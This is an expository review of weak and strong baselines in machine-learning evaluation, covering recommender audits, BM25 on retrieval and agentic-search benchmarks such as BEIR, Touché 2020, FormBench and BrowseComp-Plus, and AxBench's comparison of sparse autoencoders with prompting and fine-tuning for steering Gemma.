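Several years after the first warnings, two audits checked whether newer research had improved. The first looked at intent-aware recommenders, which try to infer why somebody is using a service, for example to compare products or to browse. Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025), in *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, started with 88 articles and kept 13 recent ones on the top-n task from leading conferences and journals. They could get the code running for five of the 13 (38%), almost exactly the rate in the 2019 study.

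They ran each model on its original data and compared it with popularity, the two nearest-neighbour methods, P3α, RP3β and the linear model EASE. They tried between 35 and 50 settings for the tunable baselines. The table gives one result per model, measured by recall@20, or by recall@10 for IDS4NR.

| Model | Dataset | Published | Rerun | Best simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGCF (2020) | Gowalla | 0.179 | 0.173 | 0.183 (RP3β) |
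| KGIN (2021) | Alibaba-iFashion | 0.114 | 0.102 | 0.122 (item neighbours) |
| IDS4NR (2022) | MovieLens 100K | 0.143 | 0.138 | 0.185 (EASE) |
| DCCF (2023) | Gowalla, other version | 0.187 | 0.189 | 0.245 (RP3β) |
| BIGCF (2024) | Gowalla, other version | 0.208 | 0.206 | 0.245 (RP3β) |

All five models lost to at least one simple method. DCCF and BIGCF are the clearest cases, because their published scores were reproducible and every baseline except popularity beat them on all three datasets. DGCF came close on Gowalla, but only with settings that another research group had found. With its original settings, it scored 0.133.

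Another problem with KGIN was that its training and test sets for music overlapped for 17,290 of 23,566 users, so the model had been trained on some of the test answers. After Shehzad and colleagues separated the two sets, KGIN scored 0.163 and RP3β 0.253.

The audit supports the claim that IDS4NR is less accurate than the simple methods, but not that it is worse at its purpose, which is to recommend less obvious items without losing too much accuracy. On MovieLens, IDS4NR covered 54% of the catalogue, while the best baseline covered 25%. The audit's preprint says that the simple methods also won on a score combining accuracy, coverage and novelty. But in its table, IDS4NR scores higher on MovieLens, and some of the combined scores are above 1, which is impossible for an average of three numbers below 1.

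The audit's own baselines may also have fallen short of their best results. Its item-based method scored 0.056 on Amazon Books, while the same method scored 0.0736 in BARS, apparently on the same split. The higher score strengthens the case against DGCF, which scored 0.039 there. It also shows that researchers who specialise in this problem can run dozens of trials and still leave a 20-year-old method well below what it can achieve.

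### Diffusion recommenders

The other audit tested diffusion models, which power many image generators. In training, a diffusion model adds noise to data in many small steps until only noise is left, and learns to reverse each step. It can then produce a new image from pure noise. In a recommender, the data are the user's past choices, and researchers hope that removing noise will reveal what the user really likes.

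Benigni and colleagues reran four such models from the 2023 and 2024 SIGIR conferences ten times each. They compared the models with 18 baselines, trying up to 50 settings for each baseline. The table shows nDCG@10.

| Model | Dataset | Published | Mean of reruns | Best baseline shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-DiffRec (2023) | Amazon Books | 0.0565 | 0.0566 | 0.0743 (item neighbours) |
| CF-Diff (2024) | Yelp | 0.0368 | 0.0401 | 0.0463 (GF-CF) |
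| GiffCF (2024) | MovieLens 1M | 0.0962 | 0.0842 | 0.0922 (RP3β) |
| DDRM (2024) | Amazon Books, with noisy data | 0.0313 | 0.0139 | 0.0554 (item neighbours) |

GF-CF, a graph-based method from 2021, needs no step-by-step training. On Amazon Books, the item-neighbour method beat even the published scores by a wide margin.

GiffCF's published score would have beaten every baseline. But scores varied a lot between identical runs, with a standard deviation of 0.0121, and the published score is one standard deviation above the mean. By the formula above, that is about the expected score for the best of four runs. The GiffCF paper also reports tuning the settings on the test set. When Benigni and colleagues retuned the model, its score fell to 0.0712.

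Their criterion for reproducing a result was strict. The published score had to lie within one standard deviation of their mean, and if scores are normally distributed, about a third of honestly reported single runs would fail. One DDRM result counted as a failure although the published recall was 0.0601 and the rerun gave 0.0605. Picking the best of 18 baselines after seeing the test scores is also an advantage of the kind described above, but it probably doesn't explain why baselines won, because *Diffusion Models for Recommendation*, a short summary of the audit, reports that at least four baselines beat CF-Diff on every dataset and measure.

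As in 2019, the auditors mostly kept the new models' published settings, so they can't say how good diffusion recommenders might become, but they do give reasons for doubt. Adding noise until nothing else is left would erase the user's history, which makes recommendations personal. So the models add only a little, often in ten steps or fewer, and GiffCF uses three. With so little noise, they resemble denoising autoencoders, an older kind of network that repairs slightly damaged data. Also, the standard test scores models on finding the particular items a user chose, while diffusion models are best at producing many plausible alternatives.

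Benigni and Ferrari Dacrema (2026) extended the audit to nine algorithms. Only 25% of the published results were fully reproducible, and tuned simpler methods consistently exceeded the scores in the original papers.

A third audit, *Reproducibility and Artifact Consistency of the SIGIR 2022 Recommender Systems Papers* (2025), examined ten papers on graph-based recommenders and found faulty data splits, test data leaking into training, and code that didn't match the papers' descriptions. But Benigni and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Anelli and others in which some graph-based neural models did beat tuned traditional methods on some datasets.

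*Eval4DiRec* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) responds to the diffusion audit with a common framework for 14 diffusion recommenders. It standardises the data splits and the number of noise steps, which should make diffusion models comparable with one another. Researchers still need to run a well-tuned nearest-neighbour method beside them to find out whether any of them is worth using.

### Why the fault came back

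Lack of awareness poorly explains why the problem persisted. Konstan and Adomavicius had complained about "straw man" baselines in recommender research in 2013. Said and Bellogín (2026) report in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* that the 2020 study of dot products had 365 citations and 17,084 downloads by February 2026. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues had also pointed out in their larger study that almost none of the causes are specific to deep learning, so there was no reason to expect a newer kind of model to be free of them.

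Computing time doesn't explain the lack of tuning either, at least for the simple methods. On the Alibaba data, KGIN took about 33 hours to train once. Item neighbours took 141 seconds to train and 202 seconds to produce recommendations for all users, so trying 50 settings would take less than five hours. Tuning five neural baselines would take much longer, and most of these papers chose neural baselines.

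Some bad tuning now looks like good practice. The KGIN and DDRM papers gave every model vectors of 64 numbers "for a fair comparison", and the DCCF paper gave its baselines vectors of 32. A reviewer who sees the same size everywhere may reasonably think the comparison was fair. But if one method works best with 64 numbers and another needs 1,000, giving both 64 favors the first and can decide the result.

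Code sharing has improved a great deal, but it mostly covers the new model. None of the five intent-aware papers or the four diffusion papers in the 2025 audits included code for its baselines, so outsiders could check the new model's score but not those of the baselines it beat.

It's also hard to reuse someone else's tuned baseline, because datasets with the same name often differ. RP3β has a recall@20 of 0.183 on the version of Gowalla from the DGCF paper and 0.245 on the version from the DCCF paper. A researcher working with the second version can't use the BARS scores. Benigni and colleagues write that BARS-style benchmarking hasn't been widely adopted, and that most papers still use their own experimental setup.

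A paper that reuses another's setup can also reuse its weak baselines. BIGCF used the same data and evaluation code as DCCF, and most of the scores for their shared baselines are identical. BIGCF's published recall on Gowalla was 11% higher than DCCF's, but item neighbours beat both with a recall of 0.235. Rendle and colleagues had recommended comparing against existing scores that many people had tried to improve, but nobody had a reason to improve the scores of these baselines.

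This conflict of interest is probably the main cause, and it also kept search researchers away from EvaluatIR. The Netflix Prize removed the conflict by paying for accuracy regardless of where it came from.

RecSys, the field's main conference, now gives researchers some incentive to tune baselines. Since 2020 it has had a separate track for reproducibility papers, which grew from two papers in its first year to 22 in 2025. The studies of iALS and BPR both appeared there, so researchers can now publish papers on tuning old methods. Said and Bellogín found that papers in the track rely on the same few datasets and measures as the rest of the field. The track had also expanded to include surveys and proposals for new methodology, and the conference narrowed it in 2026. The track rewards researchers for tuning baselines after a new method has come out, but gives them little reason to do so before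 submitting a new method of their own.

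## 2021 to 2026: retrieval benchmarks that include BM25

Search researchers made the comparison earlier by publishing BM25's scores with each new benchmark. By 2021 they no longer doubted that neural networks could rank well, since BERT had beaten tuned keyword search on Robust04. But they didn't know how neural systems would do on material unlike their training data. Developers had trained most of these systems on MS MARCO or another large set of labelled questions, and often tested them on the same dataset. A hospital or law firm that wants to search its own files rarely has labelled queries to train on.

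### BEIR

Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021) collected 18 datasets in *BEIR* to measure this. The datasets cover nine tasks, with average document lengths from 11 to 635 words. The group tested ten systems, nearly always without training them on the target data. (DPR had trained on one of the datasets, Natural Questions, and GenQ trained on machine-written queries for each dataset's documents.) BM25 ran with Anserini's default settings. Plain BM25 did better than BM25 with RM3, which had helped so much on Robust04.

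The table shows nDCG@10 for BM25, two dense retrievers (TAS-B and ANCE) and a neural reranker that reorders BM25's top 100 documents. All three neural systems were trained on MS MARCO.

| Dataset | BM25 | TAS-B | ANCE | BM25 with reranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MS MARCO (training data)* | 0.228 | 0.408 | 0.388 | 0.413 |
| TREC-COVID (COVID-19 papers) | 0.656 | 0.481 | 0.654 | 0.757 |
| BioASQ (biomedical papers) | 0.465 | 0.383 | 0.306 | 0.523 |
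| NFCorpus (medicine) | 0.325 | 0.319 | 0.237 | 0.350 |
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 0.329 | 0.463 | 0.446 | 0.533 |
| HotpotQA (two-step questions) | 0.603 | 0.584 | 0.456 | 0.707 |
| FiQA (finance) | 0.236 | 0.300 | 0.295 | 0.347 |
| Signal-1M (tweets) | 0.330 | 0.289 | 0.249 | 0.338 |
| TREC-NEWS (news) | 0.398 | 0.377 | 0.382 | 0.431 |
| Robust04 (news) | 0.408 | 0.427 | 0.392 | 0.475 |
| ArguAna (counter-arguments) | 0.315 | 0.429 | 0.415 | 0.311 |
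| Touché 2020 (arguments) | 0.367 | 0.162 | 0.240 | 0.271 |
| CQADupStack (duplicate questions) | 0.299 | 0.314 | 0.296 | 0.370 |
| Quora (duplicate questions) | 0.789 | 0.835 | 0.852 | 0.825 |
| DBPedia (people, places and things) | 0.313 | 0.384 | 0.281 | 0.409 |
| SCIDOCS (citations) | 0.158 | 0.149 | 0.122 | 0.166 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 0.753 | 0.700 | 0.669 | 0.819 |
| Climate-FEVER (fact checking) | 0.213 | 0.228 | 0.198 | 0.253 |
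| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.665 | 0.643 | 0.507 | 0.688 |

TAS-B and ANCE, both dense retrievers, score far higher than BM25 on MS MARCO. On the other 18 datasets, TAS-B beats BM25 on eight, GenQ on six, and ANCE on only four. DPR beats it only on Natural Questions, which was part of DPR's training data. A developer who tested a dense retriever on MS MARCO alone would have badly overestimated how well it works on other datasets.

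The reranker beat BM25 on 16 of the 18 datasets, with an average gain of 11%. It needs BM25 to find the 100 documents it reranks. With a million documents on an ordinary processor, a query took about six seconds with the reranker and 0.02 seconds with BM25 alone.

Thakur and colleagues published BM25's scores on BEIR, code to reproduce them and a leaderboard, and they welcomed methods of all kinds. BEIR doesn't require later authors to run BM25 or include it in their tables, but they gain little by leaving it out, because readers can look up its score on the same dataset. Publishing the scores requires no enforcement, though it is a much weaker measure than the ban on weak baselines that Lin had proposed.

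Systems built on newer dense retrievers do much better on these datasets. *Latent Terms* (2026) reports scores for an unusual hybrid that extracts a vocabulary from a dense retriever and applies BM25 to those terms instead of to words. With default settings, it beats the 2021 BM25 scores on 13 of 14 datasets (MS MARCO and 13 from BEIR) and averages 0.527 against BM25's 0.425. The exception is Touché 2020. However, BEIR has been public for five years, so newer retrievers may well have trained on some of its datasets. In several 2026 studies that used patents, long web pages or company files, BM25 still beat dense retrievers not trained on that material.

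### Documents that nobody judged

Some of BM25's good results in 2021 came from gaps in the relevance judgements, because unjudged documents count as irrelevant. On TREC-COVID, only 6.4% of the documents in BM25's top ten lacked a judgement, compared with 14.4% for ANCE and 31.8% for TAS-B, which are both dense retrievers. Thakur and colleagues filled the gaps by judging 980 more pairs of queries and documents, without knowing which system had found each document. This put ANCE clearly ahead of BM25, as its score rose from 0.654 to 0.735 while BM25's rose only from 0.656 to 0.668.

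BM25's lead looked safest on Touché 2020. The task is to search 382,545 arguments from debate websites for good ones about 49 controversial questions, such as whether to ban bottled water. In *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models on the Touché 2020 Argument Retrieval*, Thakur, Kamalloo and colleagues (2024) listed 23 published neural systems, all of which scored below BM25's 0.367. The researchers then looked at what the neural systems were retrieving.

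About a fifth of the collection consists of texts under 20 words, and many of these are debate moves that contain no argument. For the query "Should social security be privatized?", the top result from the dense retriever DRAGON+ had a fitting title, but its whole text was the word "Pass". Short texts not rated relevant made up 51.6% of TAS-B's top ten results, compared with 0.8% of BM25's.

The judgements were also incomplete, because the original organisers had pooled only the top five results from 12 runs. At least 60% of the top ten results from every tested system had no judgement. Thakur and colleagues removed the titles and the very short texts, then had people with debating experience judge 1,064 of the unjudged pairs. More than three quarters were relevant.

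| nDCG@10 on Touché 2020 | Original data | Short texts and titles removed | Missing judgements added too |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.367 | 0.467 | 0.785 |
| CITADEL+ (several vectors per document) | 0.339 | 0.362 | 0.703 |
| SPLADEv2 (learned word weights) | 0.272 | 0.326 | 0.679 |
| DRAGON+ (dense) | 0.249 | 0.340 | 0.718 |
| Contriever (dense) | 0.205 | 0.303 | 0.650 |
| TAS-B (dense) | 0.162 | 0.306 | 0.682 |

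BM25 still outscores all five neural systems, but the margins changed a lot. TAS-B originally scored less than half as much as BM25 and now scores 87% as much. The gap narrowed for all three dense retrievers and widened for the other two systems, so CITADEL+, originally the strongest of the five, now scores below DRAGON+.

The cleaning wasn't neutral, since removing titles helped BM25 the most. The group also chose the 20-word cutoff because it gave the best scores on the test queries, and the new assessors agreed with each other only modestly. But there is separate evidence that dense retrievers have a problem with length. When the group added copies of a document's text to its end, which shouldn't make the document less relevant, BM25 scored the document at least as high as before in 99.6% of cases, while TAS-B did so in only 35.2%.

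Newer benchmarks seem to use the corrected judgements. hakari-bench's *NanoMTEB-v2 / touche2020_v3* lists 1,704 relevant judgements for the same 49 questions, up from 932 in the original.

### Queries written from the answers

BM25 can also win because the test queries share too many words with the right answers. *FORMBENCH* (Venugopal, Olivetti and Welch, 2026) tests retrieval on patents for chemical formulations such as coatings, cosmetics and drugs. For each query, Claude Sonnet 4 read a passage and wrote a question that the passage answers. A system then has to find that passage among about a million others, most of them from patents in the same area of chemistry.

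On FormBench, BM25 scored 0.375 and beat every dense retriever that hadn't been trained on the benchmark's data. The best of these, a chemistry model called ChEmbed, scored 0.246. The general-purpose Qwen3-Embedding scored 0.232, and OpenAI's larger embedding model scored only 0.009. After fine-tuning on FormBench's training queries, Qwen3-Embedding scored 0.409 and was the only system to beat BM25.

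Venugopal and colleagues acknowledge that a question written from a passage tends to reuse the passage's words. To see how much this mattered, they had GPT-4o rewrite 1,500 test queries once, and then repeatedly until the word overlap with the passage fell to 75% and then 50% of its original level.

| nDCG@10 | Original queries | One rewrite | 75% of the overlap | 50% of the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
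| BM25 | 0.377 | 0.294 | 0.135 | 0.085 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 0.238 | 0.220 | 0.155 | 0.123 |
| GTE-large | 0.211 | 0.192 | 0.144 | 0.117 |
| Nomic | 0.153 | 0.142 | 0.096 | 0.073 |
| Qwen3-Embedding, fine-tuned | 0.415 | 0.372 | 0.267 | 0.216 |

BM25 lost 77% of its score, while the neural systems in the table lost between 45% and 52%. BM25 scored well above all three untuned dense retrievers on the original queries but below two of them on the most heavily rewritten ones.

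The rewritten queries may instead be unfair to BM25. Nobody has checked whether they kept their meaning, and a chemist who wants a particular surfactant would probably type its name. BM25 still beat the untuned systems after a single rewrite, which perhaps produces the most natural queries. Measuring BM25's lead in practice would require queries from working chemists, which Venugopal and colleagues list as future work.

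FormBench also has a version of Touché's problem with missing judgements. The checks made sure that a query fitted its passage better than two passages from other patents. But the corpus also contains the rest of the same patent, and a system gets no credit for finding another part of it that answers the query equally well.

### BrowseComp-Plus

The baseline can also be flawed. The clearest example comes from search agents, language models that run a search, read the results and decide what to search for next, often dozens of times before answering.

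OpenAI's BrowseComp tests such agents with 1,266 questions whose answers are short but very hard to find. One is to name a school that an artist mentioned in a November 2019 interview. The clues are that the artist called social media "dangerous" and grew up in a town of about 114,000 people whose name took its current spelling around 1316. Agents usually use a live web search engine, and the web keeps changing, so it's hard to tell whether a better result comes from the language model or the search engine.

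Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) used a fixed set of documents in *BrowseComp-Plus*. They had OpenAI's o3 model search for web pages supporting each answer, and 14 students spent more than 400 hours checking the pages and searching for replacements. This left 830 questions. The researchers then added misleading pages, which they found by searching Google for parts of each question. The final set has 100,195 documents averaging 5,179 words.

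The benchmark came with results for several retrievers. Each search returned five documents, cut to their first 512 tokens. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with BM25 and 70.1% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a large dense retriever. For GPT-4.1 the scores were 14.6% and 35.4%. A reader could easily have concluded from these scores that keyword search couldn't handle such questions.

Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, traced much of the problem to BM25's settings, which corrected too little for document length. BM25 was the worst of five retrievers at finding whole documents with the original settings, but became highly competitive with $k_1 = 10$ and $b = 1$. They chose those values on all the test queries, a limitation they acknowledge, so the exact scores are somewhat too favourable. But BM25 also did well when they avoided the length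 problem by splitting the documents into 2.8 million short passages. It beat the neural retrievers in most of those comparisons, and an agent using it with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, reached 57.2%. Adding a neural reranker raised the best result to 68.9%, close to GPT-5's score with the dense retriever.

Meng and colleagues also found a reason the neural retrievers underperformed. Agents write queries like experienced web searchers, using keywords and quoted phrases, while most of the neural retrievers had been trained on ordinary questions. Rewriting the agents' queries as full questions significantly improved the neural retrievers' results.

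### Pi-Serini

In May 2026, Hsu, Yang and Lin released an agent built around a better-configured BM25 (*Rethinking Agentic Search with PI-SERINI*). They compared it with the agents from BrowseComp-Plus, using the same language model.

| GPT-5 agent | Retriever | Correct answers | Evidence documents the agent saw | Cost of the full test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released with the benchmark | BM25 | 58.3% | 61.7% | $400 |
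| Released with the benchmark | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 73.0% | 79.0% | $361 |
| Pi-Serini | BM25 | 74.6% | 62.7% | $95 |

The first two accuracy scores are about three points higher than the original scores because Hsu and colleagues regraded the released answers with a different model as judge. Pi-Serini leads the dense retriever by 13 questions out of 830, which could easily be chance, but its gain of 16.3 points over the earlier BM25 agent is far too large to be chance.

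However, Pi-Serini differs from the earlier agent in several ways:

- BM25 runs with $k_1 = 25$ and $b = 1$.
- Each search retrieves 1,000 documents instead of five. The agent sees extracts from the first five and can page through the rest.
- The agent can open a document and read all of it.
- Each question has a limit of 300 seconds instead of a maximum number of steps.

Hsu and colleagues ran Pi-Serini with GPT-5.4 on 100 questions, changing only the BM25 settings. Accuracy was 64% with Anserini's defaults ($k_1 = 0.9$, $b = 0.4$) and 82% with the new settings.

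The BM25 formula shows why. In a document of average length, a word that occurs $f$ times contributes $f/(k_1+f)$ of its rarity weight. Ten occurrences therefore count this many times as much as one:

$$\frac{10/(k_1+10)}{1/(k_1+1)}=\frac{10\,(k_1+1)}{k_1+10}$$

At $k_1 = 0.9$ this is 19/10.9 = 1.74, and at $k_1 = 25$ it is 260/35 = 7.43. The default works well for short passages, where a single mention of a word is strong evidence of the topic. In a 5,000-word web page, a single mention may be almost no evidence, while ten suggest that the page is about the subject.

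The other setting, $b$, adjusts for page length. Suppose two pages each mention "Crawley", the artist's home town, ten times, but one is of average length and the other is ten times as long. With the defaults, the word contributes 10/(0.9 + 10) = 0.917 of its weight to the first page and 10/(4.14 + 10) = 0.707 to the second, so the shorter page gets only 1.3 times as much. With $k_1 = 25$ and $b = 1$, the shares are 10/35 and 10/260, and the shorter page gets 7.4 times as much. At $b = 1$, a word's contribution depends only on its fraction of the text, so a very long page no longer ranks highly just because it mentions so many things.

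These values are also far outside the ranges that Robertson and Zaragoza described as reasonable. A careful researcher could have tried hundreds of settings within those ranges and still ended up with a poor baseline.

The effect of search depth is less clear. Retrieving 1,000 documents instead of five raised the share of evidence documents that appeared anywhere in the results from 70.5% to 95.8%, but the share that the agent looked at never rose above 74.7%. Hsu and colleagues don't report how depth changed accuracy. Their headline figure for retrieved evidence, over 90% for most language models, isn't comparable with the earlier agents' figures because it counts documents that the agent never saw.

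The reading tool probably helped Pi-Serini, though nobody has tested its effect separately. With GPT-5, Pi-Serini saw far less of the evidence than the dense agent (62.7% compared with 79.0%) but answered slightly more questions correctly. The earlier agents could read only the first 512 tokens of each document. Meng and colleagues found that letting agents read whole documents generally improved accuracy in their setup. The time limit may also have contributed. When Hsu and colleagues replaced it with a maximum of 100 steps, accuracy fell from 82% to 76%, but a difference of six questions out of 100 isn't strong evidence.

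Hsu and colleagues tuned the settings on 100 questions sampled from the benchmark's 830, then reported results on all 830. They don't say whether the 18-point gain comes from the same 100 questions. In that comparison, GPT-5.4 scored 82% on 100 questions, but it scored 73.3% on the full set, so the smaller set was either easier or favoured by the tuning. Even if tuning had inflated accuracy on 100 questions by ten points, the overall score would have risen by only 1.2 points. Removing that gain would erase most of the lead over the dense retriever but little of the improvement over the earlier BM25 agent.

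The most important missing experiment is Pi-Serini with a dense retriever. Its BM25 had better settings, deeper results and a reading tool, while the dense retriever it beat had only the original interface. This reverses the familiar unequal comparison, in which BM25 is the disadvantaged baseline. The interface can matter a great deal. In a simpler agent that Meng and colleagues ran, GPT-5.2 with the same dense retriever answered 45.1% of the questions, while Pi-Serini with GPT-5.2 and BM25 answered 70.5%. Pi-Serini therefore shows that the benchmark's BM25 baseline was weak, but not that BM25 is as good as a dense retriever for this task.

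Lin, who had campaigned against weak baselines in 2018, co-wrote both BrowseComp-Plus and Pi-Serini. Even researchers who know the problem well can overlook a weak BM25 baseline, so awareness alone isn't enough to prevent one.

### Agents that search files directly

Some agents don't use a search index. Programming assistants such as Claude Code often search with grep, a command that finds exact text in files. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) similarly let agents explore the documents in BrowseComp-Plus with terminal commands.

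*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared grep with a dense retriever on 116 questions about long chat histories, using ten combinations of language model and agent software. When the search results went straight into the model's context, grep scored higher in all ten. When the results went into a file that the agent had to open, the dense retriever scored higher in five. With grep, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex software fell from 93.1% to 55.2% when the results were delivered in a file.

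These findings should be read with some caution, because the group's own agent software started every question with 15 results from the dense retriever, even in the grep condition. Half of the comparisons therefore didn't test grep alone. A second experiment also appears to repeat the same test, but with different scores. Claude Opus 4.6 in that software first scored 93.1% with grep and 83.6% with dense retrieval, and later scored 89.7% with grep and 92.2% with dense retrieval.

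*BM25 Wins at Scale* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) tested how search systems perform as the number of documents grows. The researchers used 500 questions about the files of an invented company. Their smallest collection had 1,144 documents, made up of every relevant document and some deliberately misleading ones. They then added other company files in steps until there were 511,959 documents. They compared two simple systems with an agent that could list folders, run an exact text search and open files. One simple system ran a single BM25 search and the other a single dense search, and each gave the top five passages to the same language model. The answers were scored out of 100 for correctness and completeness combined.

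| Documents | Agent with file search | One BM25 search | One dense search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 77.4 | 74.7 | 58.1 |
| 6,980 | 69.9 | 70.1 | 51.0 |
| 42,587 | 58.9 | 61.2 | 40.7 |
| 131,876 | 50.9 | 55.2 | 36.0 |
| 511,959 | 30.7 | 50.5 | 29.9 |

The agent was slightly ahead on the smallest collections. BM25 caught up at around ten million tokens and led at every larger size, while using a small fraction of the computation.

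The group then gave the agent BM25 as its search tool and tested it on 150 of the questions. With all 511,959 documents, the agent scored 69.4 with BM25 and 36.9 with file search, while a single BM25 search scored 54.8. The file-search agent used relevant documents well, scoring 85.9 on questions where it found at least one, compared with 73.8 for the single BM25 search. But it found one for only 39% of the questions, while the BM25 agent did so for 78%. Repeated searching therefore helps, as long as each search ranks the whole collection.

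However, file search was a fairly weak comparison at the largest sizes. Its text search returned at most 30 file names, in no order of relevance, so searching half a million documents for a common word produced an almost arbitrary selection. The agent could also make only 80 calls to the language model per question, and it reached that limit on 31% of the questions at full size. Accuracy fell on the other questions too, so the limit doesn't fully explain the drop.

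The dense retriever was also at a disadvantage because it was the smallest model in the Qwen3-Embedding family, with 0.6 billion parameters compared with 8 billion for the one in BrowseComp-Plus. BM25 still beat dense retrieval when the group reworded the questions, but they tested this only on two small collections, where the file-search agent already beat BM25. Nobody knows whether BM25 would still beat the agent on the full-size collection if the questions were reworded.

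Researchers are now moving to far larger collections. *CORE* (November 2026) tests agents on the 830 original BrowseComp-Plus questions and on the subset answerable from a separate collection of 553 million web documents.

### What a built-in baseline prevents

A built-in baseline prevents authors from hiding how a simple method performs on the same test. It also makes mistakes easier to correct. Chen and colleagues had fixed the documents and released their agents' answers, so Meng and colleagues could try other BM25 settings within about six months, and Hsu and colleagues could regrade the original answers. In recommender research, where authors rarely share the code for their baselines, similar mistakes went unnoticed for years.

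But a benchmark's official score can also spread a mistake to everyone who uses it. Suppose a team had combined GPT-5 with a new retriever in late 2025 and scored 65%. Its paper would have reported a nine-point lead over BM25 on a public benchmark, with a baseline the team hadn't chosen or altered. The team would have had no obvious reason to doubt the comparison, but a better BM25 agent with the same language model scores nearly 75%.

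A built-in baseline also can't show whether the test is sound. On Touché 2020, people had to read the results, not just BM25's score, to find that other systems were losing partly because of one-word debate posts and missing judgements. On FormBench, it took a further experiment with reworded queries to show how much BM25 depended on shared words.

A benchmark's makers can at least show how much the settings matter. In *GreekBarRetrieval* (2026), a benchmark for searching Greek law, the official baseline is BM25 with the software's default settings. A separate table reports scores after tuning on the test queries, marked as an upper limit because nobody could have chosen those settings in advance. Tuning raised the share of relevant documents that ranked in the top 100 only modestly, from 0.36 to 0.41, while having a language model rewrite the queries raised it to 0.60. Tuning BM25 on the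 rewritten queries raised that share by only another 0.01 and lowered nDCG@10 from 0.20 to 0.18.

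## 2025 to 2026: AxBench and the dispute over sparse autoencoders

In January 2025, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), by a group based mostly at Stanford, brought built-in baselines to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. It compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with prompting, fine-tuning and other interpretability methods on hundreds of concepts. SAEs were popular in the field partly because of striking demonstrations. In the most famous, from 2024, Anthropic researchers strengthened a single SAE feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. This showed that a feature can change what a model writes, but a sentence in the prompt might do this better.

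### The concepts and the two tasks

The concepts in AxBench are descriptions of SAE features. Google DeepMind had released a large collection of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models, and the website Neuronpedia publishes a short description of each feature, written by a language model from the texts that activate it. Wu and colleagues took 500 descriptions, such as "terms related to apple trees", for each of four settings: layers 10 and 20 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and layers 20 and 31 of the 9-billion-parameter model. Every concept therefore has an SAE feature that is supposed to represent it, which should, if anything, help the SAEs.

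For each concept, AxBench pairs 72 training texts that contain it, written by GPT-4o-mini, with 72 texts that don't. Most of the methods learn from these examples. The plain SAE doesn't need them, because its dictionary already exists and Neuronpedia supplies the label.

In the detection task, a method scores each new text for how strongly the concept is present. AxBench evaluates these scores by AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept gets a higher score than a random text without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

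In the steering task, Gemma answers ten ordinary instructions per concept while the method tries to work the concept into the answers. Methods with a strength setting try several values, choose the best one on five of the instructions, and use it on the other five. GPT-4o-mini then gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept ($C$), for responding to the instruction ($I$) and for fluency ($F$). The final score is the harmonic mean,

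$$\text{score}=\frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{C}+\dfrac{1}{I}+\dfrac{1}{F}}$$

which is 0 if any of the three is 0 and 2 if all of them are 2.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) includes rated answers that show this rule's effect. With a "China" feature strengthened, Gemma answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The judge gave 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for the instruction. An ordinary average would be 1, but the harmonic mean is 0. With an "alcohol" feature strengthened, Gemma correctly translated "good evening" as "Bonsoir" and then added a warning about excessive drinking. It got 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so it scored 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. A plain "Bonsoir" would have scored 0, because it has nothing to do with alcohol.

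The rule stops a method from winning by ignoring either half of the task. It also makes average scores easier to interpret. Because the ratings are whole numbers, each answer scores either 0 or at least 1, so a method with an average of 0.2 must have scored 0 on at least 80% of its answers.

### Steering scores

Difference in means is the simplest of the methods that use labelled examples. Let $P$ be the set of activation vectors from texts with the concept and $N$ the set from texts without it. The concept's direction is the average of the first set minus the average of the second:

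$$\mathbf{v}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in P}\mathbf{x}\;-\;\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in N}\mathbf{x}$$

Suppose activations had only two entries. If the vectors with the concept are (3, 1) and (5, 1), their average is (4, 1). If those without it are (1, 0) and (1, 2), their average is (1, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives $\mathbf{v}$ = (3, 0). A new vector's score for the concept is its dot product with $\mathbf{v}$, so (4, 2) scores 12 and (1, 3) scores 3. Steering adds a multiple of $\mathbf{v}$ to the activations. The method needs no training, and its only setting is the steering strength.

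For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini writes an instruction telling Gemma to include the concept, which precedes the user's request. Of the three fine-tuning baselines, full fine-tuning updates all of the model's weights, LoRA trains small matrices that it adds to the weights, and LoReFT trains edits to the activations. The group ran full fine-tuning only on the 2B model, where it scored 0.714 at layer 20, so the table below leaves it out. ReFT-r1, the group's own method, learns one direction for both detection and steering.

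| Steering score | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
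| SAE, feature chosen from labelled data | 0.157 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| Probe | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

The SAE scored lower than every baseline in the table except the probe, usually by a lot. By the reasoning above, at most 16.5% of its answers scored above zero. At least 44.7% of the answers from prompting did, because a score of 0.894 would require that many even if each of them got the full 2 points.

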